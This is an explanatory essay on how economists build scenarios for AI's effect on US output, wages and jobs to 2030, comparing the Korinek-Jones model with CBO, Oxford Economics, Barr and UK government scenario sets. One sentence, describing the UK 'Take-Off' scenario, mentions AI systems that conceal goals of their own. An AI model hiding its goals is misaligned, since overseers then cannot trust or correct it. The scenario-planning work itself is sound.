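# Scenarios for AI's effect on the US economy to 2030: how they are built and what separates a soft landing from a transformation

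## What an AI scenario for the economy is

An AI scenario for the economy describes what would happen to output, wages and jobs if AI developed in a particular way. Economists write scenarios because they cannot agree on a single number. As Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and employment forecasts range from negligible change to catastrophe. To build scenarios, economists choose several sets of assumptions, check that each set is consistent, and calculate what each would mean for the economy. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for the United States in 2030 range from an effect about as large as the internet's to an economy growing 15 percent a year.

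### Scenario, forecast and projection

Climate science has the clearest definitions of scenarios and related terms. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN's climate panel, defines a scenario as a "coherent, internally consistent and plausible description" of one possible future. A projection is any description of the future and the path that leads there, and a forecast is a projection labeled "most likely". The IPCC (2007) adds that scenarios come without likelihoods. Some economists do attach probabilities to theirs, but these are still scenarios because they describe how assumptions lead to outcomes.

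Many official numbers are conditional forecasts, which are best guesses that apply only if a stated condition holds. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget estimates for Congress, routinely produces them. In its January outlook, CBO (2026) put GDP growth at 1.8 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, and unemployment at 4.4 percent at the end of 2028. CBO calls these numbers projections, but they are forecasts in the IPCC's sense because CBO aims them at the middle of the range of likely outcomes. They are conditional because CBO assumes that current law stays in place. If Congress passed a large tax cut and growth came out at 2.5 percent, we would learn little from the miss about the quality of CBO's economics. The growth figure in CBO's central path already includes some productivity gains from generative AI.

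Central banks have to make an assumption about their own behavior, because next year's inflation depends on the interest rates they will set. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) describes how the Bank of England conditions its forecasts on the rates that financial markets expect, and shows that markets are poor guides. In 2010–11, they expected rate increases that never came. A forecast based on the wrong path for interest rates can miss even when the model is sound.

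A scenario can fail because its assumptions contradict each other or because its outcomes don't follow from them. It doesn't fail just because the events it describes never happen, since it is not a forecast.

A set of scenarios lets its author bound an outcome without predicting it. The author picks low and high values for the uncertain inputs, near the edges of what informed people believe, and works out the result at each end. Someone who accepts the model, and whose own beliefs about the inputs fall in between, should usually expect a result in between. This range is weaker than a confidence interval because it has no stated probability of containing the true outcome, and a force missing from the model can push the economy outside it. A middle case can also produce the highest or lowest value of some quantities. Compared with what it would have been without AI, workers' total income in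 2030 in the three cases of Korinek and colleagues is 0.6 percent higher in the mildest case, 1.4 percent higher in the middle case and 0.5 percent higher in the most drastic one.

Coroneo regards scenarios and density forecasts as complements. A density forecast assigns probabilities to the whole range of outcomes, while a scenario traces the effects of one particular risk. Choosing scenarios is difficult because an omitted case may matter a good deal for policy, but adding more cases soon makes the message unclear.

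Some agencies use both forecasts and scenarios. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* sets four less favorable scenarios beside the agency's own economic forecast. Each departs only slightly from the forecast, adding between $166 billion and $379 billion, or at most 1.6 percent, to a projected ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion. There is no agreed central forecast for AI's effect on the economy, so analysts have to rely more on scenarios.

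### Where the practice came from

The scenario method began in military planning. In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn, a defense analyst at the RAND Corporation, started telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the business magazine strategy+business. A similar practice developed in France around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), the Americans came to attach likelihoods to their outcomes, while the French came to ask which future ought to happen.

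In 1965 the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought in a computer system for financial planning with a six-year horizon. The system got a lot wrong even within the six years, and Shell shut it down in the early 1970s. Also in 1965, Shell assigned a company veteran, Ted Newland, to think about the future. Newland and his colleague Pierre Wack required only that a scenario be plausible. In 1971 and 1972 their team sketched a world in which oil-producing countries gained power over the market and then found it in their interest to cut output. The oil embargo of 1973 made the reputation of scenario planning. Wack later observed that forecasts tend to be wrong when people need them most. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) connects his remark to forecasters' assumption that tomorrow will look much like today.

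Shell also had a problem that affects any set of three scenarios. Managers tended to take the middle one as the best guess, Wilkinson and Kupers report, and from 1989 the company's planners normally wrote two.

*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a study of Shell's scenario archives, reports that the company also used scenarios to shape how other people saw oil. The oil producers' organization OPEC and the Club of Rome, known for its 1972 report on the limits to growth, were both arguing that oil was a limited resource. Shell's planners responded with scenarios in which innovation overcame those limits. Shell also sent its first scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC.

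Governments also took up the method, some of them recently. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and advised it to replace its fan charts, which show a forecast as widening bands of probability, with alternative scenarios. The Bank has since adopted a scenario-based approach, according to Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*.

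The economist Anton Korinek argued for applying the method to advanced AI. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, might arrive in 5 to 20 years, but other AI researchers were skeptical. Given this uncertainty, *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) recommended that governments prepare for several futures at once, much as an investor holds a portfolio. They should test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against each future and fix whatever fails. The article used three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) described the aim as finding strategies that work reasonably well in all the scenarios.

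The portfolio argument is incomplete because an investor also needs probabilities to decide how much to put into each asset. In 2023 Korinek gave each of the three scenarios a probability of more than 10 percent. That is enough to justify preparing for all three, but too imprecise to determine how much to spend on each.

### The Anthropic Institute model

The Anthropic Institute published Korinek's later set of scenarios, written with Charles I. Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude AI models. The scenarios start from a handful of assumptions, chiefly how much work AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much it saves on each task and how often it replaces a worker rather than helping one. These assumptions produce paths to 2030 for GDP, wages, the division of income, job changes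 and unemployment. Readers can enter their own assumptions in an online explorer.

In the modest case AI performs 4 percent of the economy's work by 2030, and its effect is hard to see in national statistics. In the substantial case it performs 12 percent, three quarters of that without a worker, and the economy is growing 5.4 percent a year. In the extreme case it performs 30 percent, which is almost half of today's work in management, professional, sales and office jobs, and unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent. The modest case has a clear precedent in JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of lecture slides in which Korinek described business as usual as "akin to the internet boom".

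Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. They say the scenarios are meant to make disagreements comparable, so that two economists with different expectations of AI can see which input they differ on. McCrory gave a more practical reason in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, saying that scenario modeling makes scenario planning possible. The pull toward the middle case that Shell noticed is present here too. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults and found that the median answers lead to results close to the substantial case. The survey is evidence of what the public expects from AI, but it does not make the middle case a forecast.

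Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Emi Nakamura, commented on an early draft. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* states that the company did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Their comments led to at least two changes in the model. AI can now raise the return to capital, and pay in the occupations AI affects most can now diverge from pay elsewhere. Other objections remain open, including some reviewers' doubts that exposed occupations will shrink at all. Reviewers also disagreed about how wide the range of scenarios should be. Some thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understates what the data already show.

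Shell's history is a reason to ask how the scenarios might benefit their publisher. A company that sells AI may gain if readers come to see 15 percent growth as one of three ordinary possibilities. But the same scenario leaves about one worker in eight unemployed, which is unlikely to help sell AI. The authors say that the views are their own and not necessarily Anthropic's. They also publish the equations and inputs, which is more useful to a suspicious reader because anyone can change an assumption and see how much it affects the result.

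### The quantities in a scenario

In the model, a job is a bundle of tasks. Anthropic uses the example of a nurse, who draws blood, records patients' vital signs, writes discharge instructions and orders supplies. Recording vital signs is automated if AI does it alone, while writing discharge instructions is augmented if AI drafts them and the nurse finishes them. AI cannot bathe a patient, so that task is unchanged. New tasks can also appear, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

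Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything the economy produces in a year, now over $30 trillion in the United States. Scenario authors use real GDP, which leaves out changes in prices. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital. Economists cannot observe it directly. They calculate its growth as whatever remains of GDP growth after they subtract the growth of the inputs, each weighted by its share of income:

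TFP growth = GDP growth − (labor share × labor growth) − (capital share × capital growth)

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest. Korinek and colleagues start with shares of 60 and 40 percent. They assume that without AI, GDP and capital would both grow 2 percent a year and the labor force would grow 0.33 percent. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is then 2 − (0.6 × 0.33) − (0.4 × 2), or 1 percent a year. AI can raise GDP by more than it raises TFP, because automated work also draws in more capital.

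The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force that is out of work and looking for a job. Changes in this rate and in the labor share are safer to compare than their levels. The labor share is 60 percent in the model, but Axios reported a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026, based on a different measure. The model's normal unemployment rate is 3.8 percent, while CBO estimated the actual rate at 4.5 percent at the end of 2025.

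GDP figures cause the most confusion because authors report both the level of GDP and its growth rate. Here is the substantial case, with GDP in 2024 set to 100. The 2030 values come from Korinek and colleagues, and the 2029 values are calculated from their growth rates for the final year.

| Start of year | GDP without AI | GDP, substantial case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 100 | none |
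| 2029 | 110.5 | 115.7 | 4.7% |
| 2030 | 112.7 | 122.1 | 8.3% |

"8 percent higher by 2030" compares the two GDP figures in the bottom row. "Growing 5 percent a year" compares the last two entries in the substantial column, where GDP rises from 115.7 to 122.1 in a year. (The exact published figure is 5.4 percent, measured in logarithms; ordinary division gives 5.5.) Both statements describe the same path. The level gap is everything AI has added so far, and the growth rate shows how fast it is adding more. Another year at the same rates would widen the gap to about 12 percent. If AI stopped adding anything in 2030, growth would fall back to 2 percent, but the 8.3 percent gap would remain.

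In the paper's abstract, GDP rises "by 8 percent" by 2030 in this case. That is easy to mistake for growth from today's level, but GDP in the case is 22 percent above its 2024 level. Anthropic describes the same economy as growing at twice its normal rate, which fits the average of roughly 4 percent a year from mid-2026 to 2030 better than the rate in the final year.

### Soft-landing and transformative paths

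Two labels help sort scenarios from different authors. On a soft-landing path, AI raises output while unemployment and the labor share stay within the range of recent US history. On a transformative path, growth, the labor share or unemployment moves outside its US range since the Second World War.

Korinek and colleagues give three historical benchmarks. Economic growth during the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7 percent in 1999. Annual unemployment peaked at just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. The labor share fell by a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. By these measures, the modest case is a soft landing and the extreme case is transformative on all three.

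The substantial case is on the border between a soft landing and a transformation. Its unemployment rate of 4.6 percent is ordinary, and its growth is faster than in 1999 but slower than in the rebound years of 1984 and 2021. But the labor share drops about four points in four years, nearly as far as it fell in the previous forty, and from an already low starting point. The case is arguably a soft landing for jobs, but not for how income is distributed.

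Published sets of scenarios use other names, and the same name can mean different things in different sets. "Baseline" is the least consistent. In its February budget outlook, CBO (2026) uses it for the path the economy takes if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. In the IPCC glossary, a future baseline leaves out the driving factor under study, which for AI scenarios would mean an economy without AI. Korinek used the name in 2023 for the case in which AI can do all human work within 20 years.

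## Choosing the cases, the horizon and the baseline

Anyone building a set of scenarios first has to choose which futures to describe, what year to end in, and what baseline economy to compare them with. These choices can change the results as much as assumptions about AI do.

### The cases

In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr describes three cases. In gradual adoption, AI spreads much as electricity and personal computers did, perhaps a bit faster. Productivity grows about as fast as in the late 1990s, or faster, and many displaced workers retrain. In rapid growth, which Barr calls a "jobless boom", software agents replace professionals while robots and self-driving vehicles take over many jobs in factories and transport. In stalled growth, AI developers run short of training data, electricity or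 capital, or investors pull out, so productivity gets only a small, temporary boost. Barr gives no growth or unemployment rates for any case.

Oxford Economics, the forecasting company that published *The economic impact of AI*, has four cases. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*, by two of its economists, Santaniello and Moroz (2026), describes the three settings for AI in the company's model: the share of tasks AI could do, the share it actually does, and whether it helps workers or replaces them. The baseline is the company's own forecast. In Breakthrough, firms adopt AI faster than in the baseline and workers adjust. In Disruption, adoption is also fast, but displaced workers struggle to find new roles. In Disappointment, adoption is slower and the gains fall short.

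*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, has the broadest set, with five cases. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In Take-Off, it outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and some systems conceal goals of their own.

| Set | Cases | What varies | Runs to |
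|---|---|---|---|
| Barr | Gradual adoption, rapid growth, stalled growth | Speed of AI progress and adoption | No fixed date |
| Oxford Economics | Baseline, Breakthrough, Disruption, Disappointment | Adoption, productivity gain, whether AI replaces workers | 2060 |
| Government Office for Science | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy, Take-Off | Capability, access, security, adoption, labor displacement, global cooperation | 2030, with notes on 2040 |
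| Korinek and colleagues | Modest, substantial, extreme | Pace of AI and disruption to workers, moving together | 2030 |

How much AI adds to output and how much it disrupts work are separate questions. Santaniello and Moroz's Breakthrough and Disruption scenarios have similar productivity gains, with world growth in the 2030s at close to 3 percent a year in Breakthrough and 2.8 percent in Disruption. Labor markets absorb the displaced workers in Breakthrough, but in Disruption structural unemployment rises and the lost household spending offsets part of the gain.

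The British set makes the same separation at two levels of AI capability. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 out of 5 for capability, but job losses are contained in Slow Burn and considerable in Open Frontier. One reason is that firms in Open Frontier turn to cheap open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. At the higher level, people stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth but drop out of most of them in Transformation Economy. The Government Office for Science had treated job losses as part of adoption in its 2023 set. It separated the two for 2026 to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs.

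Korinek and colleagues also describe two dimensions, the pace of AI and its disruptiveness, but their three cases raise both at once. From the modest case to the extreme one, reach rises from 20 to 50 percent of tasks, use from 20 to 60 percent, and the automation share from 50 to 90 percent, while the new-task ratio falls from 0.5 to zero. Displaced cognitive workers also find it harder to get jobs in other occupations. But employers in the growing occupations post job openings fastest in the extreme case, which partly offsets the disruption.

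A footnote in the paper describes a scenario that combines the substantial case's reach, use and gain per task with the extreme case's automation, new tasks and job search. It also makes the supply of capital less responsive, with an elasticity of 1 instead of 3. GDP ends up 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, only a little less than the substantial case's 8.3 percent. But workers' total income is now lower than it would have been without AI, by 4.3 percent of GDP, or about 7 percent of their pay. Making up the loss to cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme case, even though unemployment is far higher there.

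The opposite mix is also possible, with reach, use and gain per task from the extreme case and the automation share and new-task ratio from the modest one. If displaced workers found new jobs at once, the paper's formulas imply that GDP would be about 24 percent above the no-AI path and the labor share would be about 57 percent. That GDP gain is almost three times the substantial case's, with a smaller fall in the labor share. Around 9 percent of cognitive jobs would still disappear, so unemployment would depend on how quickly those workers found other work.

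When everything in the scenarios grows together from one case to the next, readers can easily conclude that serious harm to workers comes only with spectacular growth. A finance ministry that planned this way would relax on seeing moderate growth and be unprepared for the case in the footnote. People's expectations don't fit this pattern either. In Korinek and colleagues' survey, the median answer for AI's reach in 2030 was 44 percent of tasks, between the substantial and extreme cases, but the median for the automation share was 47 percent, slightly below the modest case. Readers can enter a mix like this in the online explorer, but most people who hear about the model will see only the three cases.

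Each added dimension makes a set of scenarios harder to manage because it doubles the number of combinations. In 2023 the Government Office for Science took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Its team removed the implausible and contradictory ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The resulting set still has gaps, because its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI is used more, although the team acknowledges that legal, organizational and cultural barriers could limit the use of even very capable systems. For a study of the economy alone, four cases would cover the main possibilities: a small and a large gain, each with mild and severe disruption.

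### The horizon

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model leaves out rapid advances in robotics. AI affects only cognitive work in the model, so people who lose office jobs can find work on construction sites and in kitchens and hospitals. In the extreme case, wages outside the cognitive occupations end up 34 percent above the no-AI path because labor there has become scarce. Capable robots would leave fewer of these jobs for displaced office workers. In Barr's rapid-growth case, which includes such robots, the remaining work is concentrated in a few manual or highly skilled trades and in jobs where customers want a human being.

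The end date also affects how different the cases look. The three cases diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a set that ended that year would have shown three similar economies. Korinek and colleagues assume that reach and use rise along S-shaped curves, and in the substantial case both are still climbing steeply in 2030. If the curves continued, AI in that case would do 30 percent of the economy's work by about the middle of 2032, the same share as in the extreme case in 2030. The modest case would get there around 2040. Much of the difference between the cases is therefore in timing, though they also differ in how much AI saves on each task and how often it replaces a worker.

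Small differences in growth become large over a long horizon, so an effect of AI that is hard to see in 2030 can still matter a great deal for the national debt in 2056. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) looks 30 years ahead because it studies federal debt. In the mildest of its four cases, AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector. Because that sector is about three quarters of the economy, the direct effect on GDP growth is 0.38 points a year. After four years, GDP is about 1.5 percent higher from this direct effect, almost the same as the modest case's gain. With the investment that faster TFP growth draws in, GDP is 5 percent higher after one decade, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three.

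A longer horizon also gives slow processes time to finish. By 2030 in the extreme case, AI's boost to research has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent, but a research boost of that size, if it lasted, would eventually raise the stock by 10 percent. Capital would also have time to adjust. If it were in perfectly elastic supply, as standard models assume for the long run, the average wage in the extreme case would be 30 percent above the no-AI path instead of 10 percent. Without robots, the same assumptions therefore make AI look worse for wages by 2030 than over a longer period.

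Unemployment can look milder over 30 years than over four. Dynan and colleagues point out that if demand for a skill fades slowly, some workers retire and newcomers choose other fields, so fewer people lose their jobs. Studying layoffs requires a short horizon with monthly or yearly detail, while studying pensions or debt requires a long one, which involves more guesswork. The British scenarios describe 2030 in detail but make only a few points about 2040 for each case, because outcomes become much more uncertain.

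### The baseline

Korinek and colleagues measure AI's effects against a hypothetical economy without AI, in which GDP grows 2 percent a year, unemployment stays at 3.8 percent and there are no recessions. This baseline makes AI's effect easy to isolate, because any difference from it must come from AI.

The Congressional Budget Office's projection is meant to describe the actual economy, with its tariffs, tax laws and falling immigration. In CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), GDP grows an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. That is slower than the no-AI path, even though CBO expects AI to raise growth somewhat. Unemployment reaches 4.6 percent in 2026 and falls to 4.2 percent by 2032.

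Results can change meaning when moved from one baseline to the other. The substantial case ends with unemployment of 4.6 percent in 2030, 0.8 points above the model's normal rate of 3.8 percent. CBO expects the same 4.6 percent in 2026, but for quite different reasons, and the model's normal rate is just below the range of 3.9 to 5.4 percent to which CBO gives a two-thirds chance that year. The useful result is therefore the rise of 0.8 points, which would bring unemployment to a little over 5 percent in 2030 if added to CBO's path.

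The choice of baseline also affects how much growth is credited to AI. Suppose GDP grows 2.2 percent in 2029. An analyst using the no-AI path would credit AI with 0.2 points. An analyst who started from CBO's average of 1.8 percent and removed its allowance for AI, about 0.1 points, would credit AI with 0.5 points.

Bove (2026), in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reports CBO's estimate that AI will raise output in 2036 by 1 percent. According to Dynan and colleagues, CBO's allowance for AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector. The two figures agree, because Dynan and colleagues calculate that 0.5 points of extra TFP growth raises GDP by 5 percent in a decade, so 0.1 points should raise it by 1 percent.

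Anyone who adds an AI scenario to CBO's projection without removing this allowance counts some of AI's effect twice. CBO's GDP for the start of 2030 is indexed to 100 here. If the allowance builds up evenly from 2026, AI accounts for about 0.4 percent of GDP by then, so GDP without AI would be 99.6. The modest case raises that by 1.6 percent, to 101.2. Applying the 1.6 percent to CBO's figure instead gives 101.6.

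| Case | AI's effect on GDP | Correct GDP (CBO = 100) | GDP with double counting | Error as share of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 101.2 | 101.6 | 25% |
| Substantial | 8.3% | 107.9 | 108.3 | 5% |
| Extreme | 32.4% | 131.9 | 132.4 | 2% |

The mistake inflates AI's contribution by a quarter in the modest case but hardly matters in the extreme one. It grows with the horizon, reaching about 1 percent of GDP by 2036. Dynan and colleagues avoid it by defining their cases as effects beyond those already in CBO's projections. Their 0.5 points therefore correspond to a total AI contribution of 0.6 points a year in the first decade. The total for later decades is unknown because CBO has not published its AI assumption for them.

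The allowance may also be too small. Columbia Gorge News quotes Elmendorf, a former CBO director, as saying that in a forecast of his own he would now "put in a bigger boost from artificial intelligence". The more AI a baseline contains, the larger the possible double count. In Oxford Economics' baseline, AI makes the US economy 3.5 percent more productive over the next decade and 4.5 percent in the long run. In Breakthrough, GDP in the G7 group of rich countries is 8 percent above a baseline that already includes AI by 2060, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the substantial case's 8.3 percent. If the baseline gain for the whole G7 is similar to the American one, the total gain in Breakthrough is closer to 13 percent, and it arrives 30 years later than the substantial case's.

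Subtracting CBO's productivity allowance from its figures doesn't quite produce an economy without AI, because the figures also include investment in AI. CBO expects business investment to grow 3.9 percent in 2026, and Bove reports that data centers and other AI spending account for much of that growth. Without AI, some of this money would have gone into other projects and some might not have been invested at all, but the allowance doesn't measure either amount.

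Nobody can observe the no-AI path, and a growth rate of 2 percent may be too high for it. Postwar growth came partly from new technologies such as computers. If AI now plays that role, the economy would grow more slowly without it. Dynan and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that other sources of productivity growth weaken as AI's contribution rises. They cite research in which output per person rose at much the same pace for a century and a half, whichever major technologies arrived. If other sources do weaken, AI could contribute everything the modest case assumes while GDP growth stayed near 2 percent.

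For mild cases, the choice of baseline can matter more than AI does. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the Trump administration expects growth of 3.0 percent a year, while CBO expects 1.8 percent. Over four years, that difference adds up to almost 5 percent of GDP, three times AI's effect in the modest case.

### Signs of a badly chosen set

A quick test is to look for two cases with similar GDP but very different unemployment or wages. If there are none, the cases probably differ along only one dimension. Oxford Economics' set has such a pair. The British set does too, though it describes the difference in words and gives few numbers. The three cases from Korinek and colleagues include no such pair, although their model could easily produce one.

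Another warning sign is a middle case that readers take for the likely one, as Shell's managers did. Leaving out probabilities doesn't prevent this, because readers supply their own. Oxford Economics states which case is its forecast. Barr similarly judges that the evidence up to February fit gradual adoption best, without ruling out the more extreme cases. An author who thinks no case is most likely can follow Shell and write an even number of cases, so that there is no middle one.

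Some sets have no case in which AI disappoints. In the modest case, the share of the economy's work done by AI still almost triples, from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 4 percent in 2030, and output rises. The model leaves out financial disruption, so it has no losses on data centers. The other three sets in the table all include a disappointment for investors, and Barr notes that the main danger then moves from the labor market to the financial sector. Dynan and colleagues leave out small effects because these would give fiscal policymakers no major new problems. That is a reason to omit a case in which AI is merely useful, but not one in which there is a crash.

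A case can also assume the success of the policy it is meant to test. In Barr's gradual-adoption case, many displaced workers retrain successfully, so a government would learn little from it about whether a retraining program was needed. The Government Office for Science avoids this problem by leaving new British government action out of all five of its cases. Departments can then add a policy to each case and ask what it would change.

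## Setting how much work AI does by 2030

How much work AI does in 2030 depends on two inputs, reach and use. Reach is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect. Use is the share of times that people or firms use AI when they do those tasks. If AI can help review contracts, contract review is within reach. If companies use AI to review four in ten contracts, use for that task is 40 percent.

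### Why only the product matters

Korinek and colleagues multiply the two inputs to get AI's share of all work:

share of work done with AI = reach × use = m × d

In the substantial case, this is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 percent. The table gives the same calculation for each case, and also for cognitive occupations alone, because those are the only occupations AI affects in the model.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
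|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cognitive work within reach | 22% | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Cognitive work done with AI | 2% | 6% | 19% | 48% |

"All work" means the tasks workers did in 2024, each weighted by its share of total pay. The figures include tasks where AI only helps a worker.

Reach and use appear in the model's formulas for output only in combination. If AI could affect 60 percent of tasks and use were 20 percent, it would raise GDP exactly as much as in the substantial case, provided it saved the same amount on each task and replaced workers as often. Two economists can therefore disagree sharply about how capable AI will be and still expect the same GDP. Between the modest and extreme cases, the share of work done with AI rises by a factor of 7.5, while the gain per task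 rises by a factor of less than three.

Setting the two inputs separately still helps because they depend on different people. AI developers extend reach by building better systems, but use depends on whether firms, regulators and customers accept them.

In the extreme case, AI does about 43 percent of cognitive work on its own, and people still do more than half without any AI. Anthropic describes AI in this case as "more productive than humans at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks" and as doing nearly all of them on its own, which can sound like near-total automation. In the model, the "vast majority" is 80 percent of cognitive work. AI is used on 60 percent of that, or 48 percent of cognitive work, and handles nine tenths of this without a worker. Anthropic adds that even this much automation would probably require AI that improves itself.

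### The path from 2026 to 2030

The model's S-shaped paths for reach and use are logistic curves, on which growth is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near a ceiling:

value at time t = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

Here k is the slope, or how steeply the curve climbs, and T is the date when it passes half the ceiling. The ceiling for use is 1, because firms could in principle use AI every time they do a task. The ceiling for reach is 0.624, the share of workers in cognitive occupations.

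Once the ceiling is set, two points determine the whole curve. The calculation is easiest with odds, here the value divided by the distance left to the ceiling. Along a logistic curve the odds grow at a constant rate, so the slope is the logarithm of their total growth divided by the number of years. There are 3.5 years between mid-2026 and the start of 2030:

k = ln(odds in 2030 / odds in mid-2026) / 3.5

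In the substantial case, the odds for use grow sixfold, from 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 to 0.40/0.60 = 0.667, so the slope is k = ln(6)/3.5 = 0.51 a year. The odds for reach grow from 0.14/0.484 = 0.289 to 0.30/0.324 = 0.926, so the slope is 0.33 a year.

Because both curves are steepening, their product rises fastest near the end. AI does about 4 percent of all work at the start of 2028, 7.1 percent at the start of 2029 and 12 percent at the start of 2030. The final year adds almost as much as the previous two and a half years.

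The share of work AI does in 2030 is chosen directly, so the starting point doesn't affect it. The starting point does affect how fast AI is spreading when the scenario ends. If reach had started at 0.28 instead of 0.14, AI would still do 12 percent of work in 2030, but the final year would contribute 3.6 percentage points of that share instead of 4.9, and economic growth that year would be lower. Revising the 2026 figures without reconsidering the 2030 ones therefore changes the final year's growth rate but barely changes the final level of GDP.

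### Evidence for reach

The 2030 values for reach come from ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 of what language models could do across the tasks that make up American occupations. As Anthropic summarizes the scale, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Korinek and colleagues took 0.2 as the low end of the resulting range, 0.3 as the middle, and 0.5 as a value near the high end.

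The mid-2026 value comes from a different measure, called observed exposure. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who is also an author of the scenario model, built it at Anthropic from records of how people use Claude. They start with a federal database of the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task is covered if a language model could speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough. A covered task counts fully where Claude does it outright and half where Claude assists. They then average across the tasks in each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

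The result is 0.22 for cognitive occupations, 0.01 for all others and 0.14 overall. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have none.

The two measures differ widely even in occupations where AI is common. According to the ratings, language models could speed up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there is 33 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory found no one using Claude to authorize drug refills for pharmacies, although that task has the top rating. Legal restrictions, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can keep a feasible task out of the usage data. The ratings do mark the limits of current use well, since only 3 percent of observed use was on tasks with a score of 0.

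Unlike the ratings alone, observed exposure also correlates with official job forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less employment growth in an occupation between 2024 and 2034 for every additional 10 points of coverage. This is weak support because the forecasts are only slightly more accurate than extending past trends.

A path that starts from observed exposure and ends at a rating mixes two definitions of reach, so the rise from 0.14 to 0.30 in the substantial case is partly real progress and partly a change in measuring method. The ratings reflect language models of early 2023, so their middle value of 0.30 arguably describes AI's reach three years before the scenarios begin. A path that used ratings at both ends would start with a much higher reach, and use would then have to start below 5 percent instead of at 10 percent to keep AI's current share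 of work at 1.4 percent.

The starting value is probably too low even by its own definition. Korinek and colleagues call it conservative because it gives assistance half weight, ignores tasks with little use and relies on data from late 2025. The model treats a task that AI only assists with as fully within reach, so the half weight doesn't fit. Counting assistance in full would raise the starting value to between 0.14 and 0.28, depending on how much of the use is assistance. The top of that range is nearly as high as the substantial case's reach in 2030. Claude's records can also miss tasks for which workers prefer a competing AI system.

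Another discrepancy is that the model weights tasks by pay, while 0.14 and the ceiling of 0.624 are based on numbers of workers. Massenkoff and McCrory found that workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations earn 47 percent more than workers with no exposure. Weighting by pay would therefore raise both figures.

### What task-length tests show about reach

The ratings from 2023 can't show how fast AI is improving, so many forecasters look at the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half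 the time.

This horizon has grown exponentially. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled about every 196 days over the full record. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March this forecast already looked too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier.

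The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were hard enough to test it. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November its researchers published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that progress was fast and increasingly hard to measure.

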